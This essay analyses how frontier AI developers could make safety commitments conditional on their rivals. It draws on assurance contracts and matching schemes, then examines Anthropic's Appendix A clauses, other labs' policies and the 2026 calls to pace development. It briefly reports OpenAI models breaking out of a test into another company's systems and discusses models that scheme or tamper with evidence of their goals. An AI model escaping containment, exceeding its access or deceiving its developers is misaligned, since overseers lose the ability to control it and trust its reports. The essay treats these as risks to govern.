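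The theorem supports bad bargains as well as good ones. If four developers adopt at the flat cost of 3 and the fifth is exempt, the adopters get 1 each and the exempt developer gets 4. All five do better than the 0 they would get without a deal, so suitable commitments could make this outcome stable too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having so many possible agreements calls for a high degree of coordination. They picture a property office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. Talking beforehand usually solves that problem, but competing developers would need a lawful way to do it.

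The theorem also assumes that each device can respond correctly to the other party's device. Lawyers in the divorce example know which lawyers are flexible, but a developer's public pledge may differ from its private instructions to staff. Kalai and colleagues leave partly observable commitments to later work. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that their mechanism requires parties to reveal their commitment strategies, which may be impractical. A signed text with fixed terms avoids some of these problems because the parties can read all of it, but they still can't read one another's training code.

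### Matching what others give

All-or-nothing adoption suits a rule such as "do not grade the reasoning". Developers can do more or less of other kinds of safety work, and economists have studied promises to match for such cases. Suppose that the five developers can apply a practice to one training run at a time, and that each application costs the developer 3 units and brings every developer a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone spends 3 units to gain 1. If its four rivals have promised to match each of its runs with one of their own, spending 3 units leads to five safer runs, which are worth 5 to it.

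Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, developed a model of such behaviour and found that identical actors with perfect information would supply an efficient amount of a shared good without any coercion. Efficient here means that no other amount could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, work through the mechanism with two countries that they call Rome and Greece:

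1. Each country announces a rate at which it will match the other's contributions.
2. Knowing both rates, each chooses how much to give directly, and then pays what it owes in matching.

If Greece offers a dollar for each dollar from Rome, every dollar's worth of the good costs Rome 50 cents. Rome can also get more of the good by raising its own matching rate, which encourages Greece to give. Each country raises its rate until getting more of the good this way costs as much as giving directly. Each then pays a share of the price that reflects what the good is worth to it, and the total amount provided is efficient.

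All of this requires both countries to keep the promises they make in the first step. Boadway and colleagues call that a strong assumption and point to unfulfilled pledges of foreign aid. They also find that an efficient outcome is possible when only one country can commit, if it can tie the size of its contribution to the other's. This is encouraging for an industry where some companies' promises are more credible than others', though a two-country model is quite different from a market with five or six rivals.

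In *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to greenhouse gas emissions. They proved that two countries with different costs and benefits would both cut emissions and both be better off than without an agreement. Extending the proof to more countries is harder. They found gaps in an earlier proof for any number of countries and left that case as an open problem.

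Laboratory evidence gives the matching theory some support. In Guttman's *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, participants tended to give more when others gave more. This fits the matching theory better than the conventional theory, in which each person treats others' contributions as fixed.

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested a simpler form of matching in an experiment, and it did well. Groups of four negotiated over investments in a common project. The members of each group differed in wealth and in how much they stood to gain. In some groups, each member chose an individual commitment. Others had to agree unanimously on a tailored amount for every member. In the remaining groups, each member proposed a single minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding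 on all who took part.

With enforcement, groups that negotiated a single minimum invested 83% of the ideal amount, compared with 45% under individual commitments and 48% under tailored ones. Tailored deals were quite good when members reached them, but only 43% of those negotiations produced an agreement. The single minimum works because members can safely make ambitious proposals. If someone else proposes less, the ambitious member owes only the lower amount. If its own proposal is the lowest, raising it raises everyone's contribution.

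Developers could borrow this rule for opaque serial depth, a measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. Each would name the strictest limit it could accept, and the loosest of these would apply to all. But one reluctant developer could name a limit so loose that it changed nothing. This was less likely in the experiment than it would be in practice, because every member benefited from the project and the rule. Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran the negotiations without enforcement, where a purely selfish player would invest nothing. The single minimum still did better than the alternatives, but it also gained the most from enforcement.

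### Paying the signers if the contract fails

An assurance contract makes signing safe, but that may not be enough to get a busy company to sign. If two or more of the five developers are going to refuse, no single signature can save the contract, and the others have no reason to sign. Tabarrok points out that even a tiny burden then discourages signing. In his flood example, the burden is a walk to the town hall. For a developer, it might be legal fees or the embarrassment of having backed a failed plan. A developer that expects the others not to sign therefore doesn't sign either, which makes the others right not to sign.

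Tabarrok therefore adds a payment. An entrepreneur offers everyone a contract and promises to pay each signer a fixed sum if too few people sign. If enough sign, the signers pay the entrepreneur, who produces the good. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract because signing is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

In the five-developer example with a flat cost, suppose a sponsor promises 0.5 to each signer if fewer than five sign. A developer that refuses gets 0, while one that signs gets 2 if the other four also sign and 0.5 if they don't all sign. All five therefore sign, the contract takes effect, and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay every depositor in full if there is a run on a bank, which can prevent the run and so never cost anything. In theory the payment can be tiny, but someone has to fund it. Nobody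 in this case sells the safety practice for a profit, so the most likely sponsors are governments and charitable foundations.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea on students in groups of ten. Each student privately knew how much a project was worth to them, and the group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars. Every project was worth far more to its group than it cost. Students could not withdraw their pledges. When contributors to failed projects received only a refund, groups funded 43.5% of projects. When those contributors also received a bonus of 20% of their pledges, groups funded 60.5%. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, groups funded 67.0%, although the difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant.

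When the students contributed matters as much as how much they gave. Without a bonus, projects that started slowly tended to fail, and students whose partners had held back early were less likely to contribute later. With a bonus available throughout, many students waited until the last seconds, and some projects failed because nobody could tell in time who would make up the difference. Students waited to see what others would do even though a refund guarantee had removed the risk of wasting money. A sponsor of a safety pledge might do better to pay only developers that sign by an early date.

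Bonuses also help when some parties would profit by holding out. In an experiment reported in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), no sale went through unless several owners accepted an offer, but an owner could earn more by refusing if enough others accepted. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the required number of acceptances nearly twice as often as groups without one.

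Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, worked out that the good is always provided, and the bonuses never paid, as long as the total offered does not exceed the good's net value. The five developers together gain 10 units from full adoption, so four payments of 0.5 are well within that limit. A sponsor that offered far more could tempt the developers to arrange a failure and share the money.

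Developers also disagree about how much the practice is worth, and the sponsor doesn't know what each one truly thinks. Tabarrok's simple model assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. When he makes each person's value private and spreads the values evenly between zero and a maximum, the entrepreneur's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

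No bonus, however large, will bring a pledge into force if the developers think full adoption is worth less than it costs them. Suppose that all five think scheming is a minor problem and value each adoption at 0.5 instead of 1. Full adoption would then be worth 2.5 to each developer but cost it 3. Four could still sign to collect the bonus, but the fifth would refuse because its signature would put the contract into force. The sponsor would then have to pay the four that signed.

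## What have developers written into their own safety policies?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main safety promise applied regardless of what its rivals did. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level, even if competitors went ahead without safeguards.

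Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

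Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI systems that can automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training that departs from the "constitution" it has published to shape its models. Its recommendation for the industry is much harder to satisfy. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its models have not picked up dangerous goals in training, allowing for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic will not follow such recommendations alone, but Appendix A of the policy sets out when its rivals' position or conduct will oblige it to do more.

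### Did Anthropic drop a core promise?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic took back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and that nothing in the new policy blocks a release in advance. He writes that the company now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again".

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments and was by then an Anthropic employee, defended the change in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that the company no longer seemed to be binding itself in advance. But he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Earlier versions of the policy support this. In a footnote to the 2024 version, for example, Anthropic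 reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The old policy was a strict standard with an escape clause, while the new one is a looser standard with promises to do more if rivals are careful. The difference matters whenever Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it had to hold back until it could show that a rival was being reckless. Now it may usually go ahead until it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful. Karnofsky's point about the old footnote does not address the part of the criticism about this shift in the burden of proof.

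GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, makes a stronger case for the change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This assumes that Anthropic would have broken or rewritten the old promise under pressure, which is plausible but untested, since by Anthropic's own account the pressure had not yet come. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It values the new risk reports and safety roadmaps but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

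### The three clauses of Appendix A

When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, as the current policy. The table lists the three commitments in that version under short names.

| Clause | What sets it off | What Anthropic must do | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead clause | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay development and deployment until it has one | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
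| Matching clause | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays as needed | No stated end, but the condition fails once any such competitor falls short |
| Upleveling clause | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to do as well or better, though not necessarily by delaying | No stated end |

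Anthropic itself judges whether any of these conditions holds. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret the text. The Board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. About once a year, an outside party reviews compliance with the main procedures only. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

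The term "highly capable" makes that judgement harder. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace must bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To apply the lead and matching clauses, it must also work out which competitors are about to cross the same threshold, without access to their data.

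The duty in Anthropic's lead clause begins only when the company has "clear evidence", but it ends as soon as the company stops believing it has a lead. A rumour about a rival's unreleased model could be enough to end it. The clause is therefore an upward promise with an escape clause, and it can require a delay of at most about the length of the lead. It is also unusual in depending only on how far behind rivals are, not on how safely they behave.

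The matching clause is an upward promise, meaning that Anthropic pledges to raise its safety efforts if its competitors do. Because the pledge depends on every relevant competitor, a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. The text also doesn't specify which competitor Anthropic must match if some are stricter than others. And since the comparison covers overall risk reduction, Anthropic could skip a particular training practice and make up for it with, say, closer monitoring. A rival considering whether to stop grading its models' written reasoning therefore could not tell from this clause whether Anthropic would do the same.

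The upleveling clause is another upward promise, and it suits anti-scheming training best. It applies once a single rival acts, and it covers today's models as well as highly capable ones. Suppose that a competitor stopped rewarding its models for shorter reasoning and published training logs to prove it. If Anthropic still used such rewards and could give them up at about the same cost, it would have to make a significant effort to do as well, even if that cost was high. The clause's weakness is that it requires only effort, so a company that tries and fails has kept its promise. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic will try to match its rivals but will not let failure delay it. That fairly describes the upleveling clause, but the matching clause does require Anthropic to wait until it has caught up.

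### Has any clause come into force?

Anthropic has not announced that any of these conditions has been met, though half of the lead clause's condition may now hold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company revised the prospectus for its stock market listing twice in the autumn of 2026. In the 2 November version, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for automated research. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the 10 November version of the prospectus, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

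These statements are compatible, but they leave the status of Appendix A unclear. The policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, while the November finding rests on models that Anthropic has not yet built. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently, the first half of the lead clause's condition is met. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and Anthropic has not claimed to have such evidence. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing, but does not connect this to the clauses about competitors.

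Outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models at that date were low. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. A rival would need that evidence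 to judge whether Anthropic's duties had begun.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

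This delay looks a lot like what the lead clause would require, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent actions as voluntary, unilateral first steps towards rules that he wants written into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. The delay shows that the company will sometimes hold back without a promise from anyone else, but it isn't evidence that a conditional commitment worked.

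The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that Anthropic has not acted on the upleveling clause. Appendix A does not require the company to announce when a clause takes effect, so it could already have copied a competitor's safeguard under that clause without outsiders knowing.

### Permission to do less

Other developers have mostly written their rivals into their policies as a reason to relax. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It attached four restrictions:

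- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

This is a fairly careful escape clause. It is closer to the narrow version that METR proposed in 2023 than to the loose sample wording in Karnofsky's primer, although it does not require OpenAI to exhaust other remedies first. OpenAI still decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met, but it must announce any adjustment. It does not appear to have announced one, and because of that requirement, its silence is more informative than Anthropic's.

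Google DeepMind's wording is much broader. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework said that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, how similar their measures would have to be, or who would decide. A developer could use this wording to justify delaying a measure or dropping one it had already adopted.

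A third approach takes rivals' models into account when measuring risk. In Meta's February 2025 framework, the most serious category covers models that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's public model already enables the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique. Microsoft's framework from the same month has assessors consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including models that anyone can download. Under both frameworks, when a rival releases a dangerous model, the measured risk of the company's own model falls without the company having to invoke or explain anything.

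Comparing a model with those already available can be reasonable, because withholding it does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one for free. The reasoning is much weaker for scheming, because a model that deceives its developers from inside their own systems is dangerous regardless of what a competitor's model does.

Anthropic's current policy also allows this kind of argument. If the company finds that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The policy requires the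 company to explain its decision, but no level of risk automatically stops it from going ahead.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The industry's oldest promise about rivals is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

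This is an upward promise in which OpenAI commits to stop competing. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to building AGI and whether its values were good enough, and a company can nearly always find fault with a competitor's values. Eight years later, OpenAI still competes with every other frontier developer and has never declared that one of them met the condition. The clause now matters mainly as history and as a warning about triggers that depend on one company's opinion of another.

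### What if every developer had the same clause?

A clause that looks sensible for one company can have very different effects once all its competitors adopt it. The earlier example of five developers helps show this.

If all five developers had Anthropic's lead clause, it could bind at most one of them, and only while that one was clearly ahead. A leader with a six-month advantage might use most of it for safety work, which would be valuable, but the other four would not be bound and would keep catching up. The clause would bind nobody in a close race, when caution is probably most needed.

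The matching clause would bind a developer only if all its competitors could make a strong safety argument. Suppose all five have highly capable models and four can already make that argument. The fifth would have to catch up. The clause would not bind the other four, because each has one competitor that falls short, though they may carry on as they are. If two developers fall short, neither has to do anything, because each has the other as a failing competitor. The clause can thus bring in a last holdout, but it can't get a group started, which is the same waiting problem the pause pledges had.

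Universal upleveling would avoid that deadlock because a single developer can trigger it. In the flat-cost version of the example, a developer gains by adopting first if it expects more than two of the other four to follow. Each follower would still save money by making a token effort that failed, so the outcome depends on whether anyone can tell a token effort from a real one. Of all the existing clauses, this one could most easily spread an anti-scheming training practice. A small change would strengthen it, such as a deadline for developers to either match the practice or publish their reason for not doing so.

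OpenAI's escape clause would be harmless if all five developers had it and obeyed it, because none of them could be the first to relax its safeguards. But if a sixth developer with no such policy released a dangerous system without safeguards, all five could lower their own to just above its level. Each might honestly judge that its own change added little to the overall risk, even though the five changes together added a lot. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would at least limit how far they could lower their safeguards.

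Measures of risk like Meta's and Microsoft's have no such floor. Each new release raises the level of danger that counts as already available, and the next developer compares its model with that higher level. Five developers could each add a little danger in turn and end up at a level none of them would have reached in a single step. If all five used Google DeepMind's wording, nothing they did would clearly break it, since each could point to the other four.

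The 2018 charter clause and Anthropic's lead clause would work better together than alone. The leading developer would use its lead to make its model safe, while the others would stop competing with it and help. This would require the leader to believe it was ahead and the others to agree that it deserved to be ahead.

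## What came of the 2026 calls to slow down together?

In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX spoke in favour of developing AI more slowly. By early December, Anthropic had slowed some of its work, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. But no developer appears to have signed an agreement requiring it to slow down if its rivals did.

### Hunger strikers, marchers and researchers

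Protesters asked for a conditional promise before any company offered one. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to stop too. A man on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office wanted that company to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Trazzi's demand was easier for an executive to accept because it required nothing of the company until its rivals agreed.

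At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and every country paused, and he said he thought so. This was one person's answer to a hypothetical question, and the condition would be extremely hard to meet. At the San Francisco rallies in March, protesters asked chief executives to turn such remarks into public commitments. None appears to have done so in the terms the protesters wanted.

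A May 2026 proposal would bypass executives by having researchers pledge to stop work once a set number of people at every lab had signed. This assurance contract between employees addresses the same fear that keeps companies from moving first. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a job and changes very little, but several hundred who stop on the same day could halt a training programme. The proposal's weakness is that it needs enough signatures at every lab, so the least willing workforce can block it for all the others.

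### What Anthropic said it expected to do

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute made the call in *When AI builds itself*, which is about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own successors. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and said the institute would help build the systems needed to verify a pause. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

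Lawfare took this to mean that a market-leading company was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably halted theirs. But "We expect that we would" is only a forecast, so the company would break no promise by carrying on. The forecast also depended on verification systems that nobody had built. When Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy the following month, the clauses about competitors still included no promise to pause if others paused.

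Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and they proposed no answers. They thought a pause by one lab alone could start immediately but would accomplish much less, since it would change which company was in front without bringing about the wider deliberation they wanted.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the call came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and the timing attracted suspicion. Sceptics saw the call as a business strategy, in which the company draws regulators' attention to frontier AI while still racing to develop it.

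### A letter that asked for tools

The next call came on 28 July, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The signatories made one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

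The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language. OpenAI added that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace, but it did not say how anyone would recognise that point.

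Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objected that the letter played down the danger. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make most readers think of today's security breaches, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was right, because it let people who disagree about the danger all sign. Because the wording is so broad, readers can infer little from a signature about whether the person would accept an actual slowdown, or at what point.

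The signatures give a rough idea of how the May proposal might fare. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9%). If the researchers' pledge had needed 5% of the staff at every lab, only Anthropic among these three would have passed, even though the letter required nothing of its signatories. Counting only researchers would raise the percentages, perhaps by a lot, since senior technical people signed in disproportionate numbers. But it would not help with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI and was missing from the list.

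### Four chief figures agree in a day

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and argued that the slowdown should begin. One reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had, he wrote, made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents behind OpenAI's July breach could cause catastrophic damage. By pacing, he meant that training would continue, but with enough time for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

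His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
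3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The first step of Amodei's plan was an unconditional promise, and the last was a promise that no company could carry out. A conditional commitment would belong in the second step. Amodei could have named a limit that Anthropic would accept once, say, three named rivals did too, but he described this step as something for the industry to coordinate and left the terms open.

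Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction and that the details needed working through.

All three men endorsed a direction, but none named a pace, a date or a condition. Altman went further on the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. He also said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing AI safety.

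Altman's reply is the nearest thing in the sequence to one developer matching another. Anthropic committed first, without a condition, and its closest rival promised the same within days. This is only weak evidence that rivals would match more demanding measures, because working with evaluators takes some staff time and privacy but need not slow a developer down.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. No SpaceX employees had signed the July letter, and Nvidia's main role in AI is making chips. According to Amodei, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

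The companies' promises had no deadlines at first. The task force that oversees them adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The first deadline is 31 December, by which each company must set up its own model safety team and hire an outside auditor to do the same job, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards.

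All six companies have the same deadline, so none has to hire an auditor first and hope that the others follow. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal notes that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The deadlines also don't require anyone to train more slowly or change how they train. They would mostly help a future pledge by putting auditors inside the companies, which would make it easier for the companies to verify each other's promises, depending on what the auditors may see and whom they may tell.

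### From "if rivals do" to "make rivals do"

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, relied more on law and less on agreement between companies. He proposed five elements for federal legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes them at length. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The law would require embedded evaluators. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. The government could also block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

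A law of this kind has the same effect as an assurance contract that every company joins, at least within one country. It also means that no company has to judge whether its rivals have done enough, as Anthropic's own policy clauses require. But it has no effect until Congress passes it.

The essay is also partly at odds with Anthropic's June statement, in which Favaro and Clark expected the company to slow or pause if others verifiably did. Amodei now wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is broadly consistent with the June statement, since the verification systems still did not exist, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which a pause that included them would address. Another was the benefits of AI, which any pause would delay. He added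 that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on the company's own beliefs, with no mention of rivals.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, but he expects much more than Lifland does from the time it gives them.

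Amodei also described a way of spreading safety practices without contracts or laws. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would lead rivals to overestimate its appeal. The mechanism also favours practices that recruits can see and admire over technical ones such as leaving a length penalty out of reinforcement learning, which few engineers would choose an employer for.

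The table sorts the year's main steps by what each one depended on.

| Step | What it depended on | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's support for a pause (January) | Every other company and country pausing | No commitment by Google |
| Researchers' pledge to stop work (May) | A set number of signatures at every lab | No known stoppage |
| Anthropic's expectation that it would slow or pause (June) | Working verification, and other frontier developers doing the same | Neither condition met |
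| Tools for pacing (July letter) | US government support for an international effort | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | Nothing, for Anthropic | Working at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI |
| Common limits on progress (September) | Other companies, with government help for some forms | No agreed limit |
| White House Accord (September) | Voluntary participation by six companies | First deadlines due on 31 December |
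| Compulsory waiting period (November) | Congress | A proposal |
| Anthropic's own waiting period (November) | Nothing | Adopted as an experiment |

Only the May pledge, which was addressed to individuals, has a trigger that an outsider could check by counting. The companies' unconditional statements led to some action, but those that depended on rivals remained opinions.

### Did the labs take up Sacks's dare?

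On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their favour. He also suggested that it might be a political stunt before the midterm elections.

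The dare is a flawed test of sincerity because a company that truly wants everyone to slow down may still decline to go first. A fairer dare would be to sign a joint agreement that binds all the companies equally. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption, which makes that dare harder to avoid, though he was talking about safety work in general.

Anthropic partly slowed down anyway. It delayed its next training run and held back full internal use of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026,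 but in response to incidents with its own models.

For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The gap of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too, since the company calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them. Few other figures allow a comparison between what a developer offers to do alone and what it offers to do alongside its rivals. Anthropic could have closed part of the gap with a matching pledge, for example by promising 30 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

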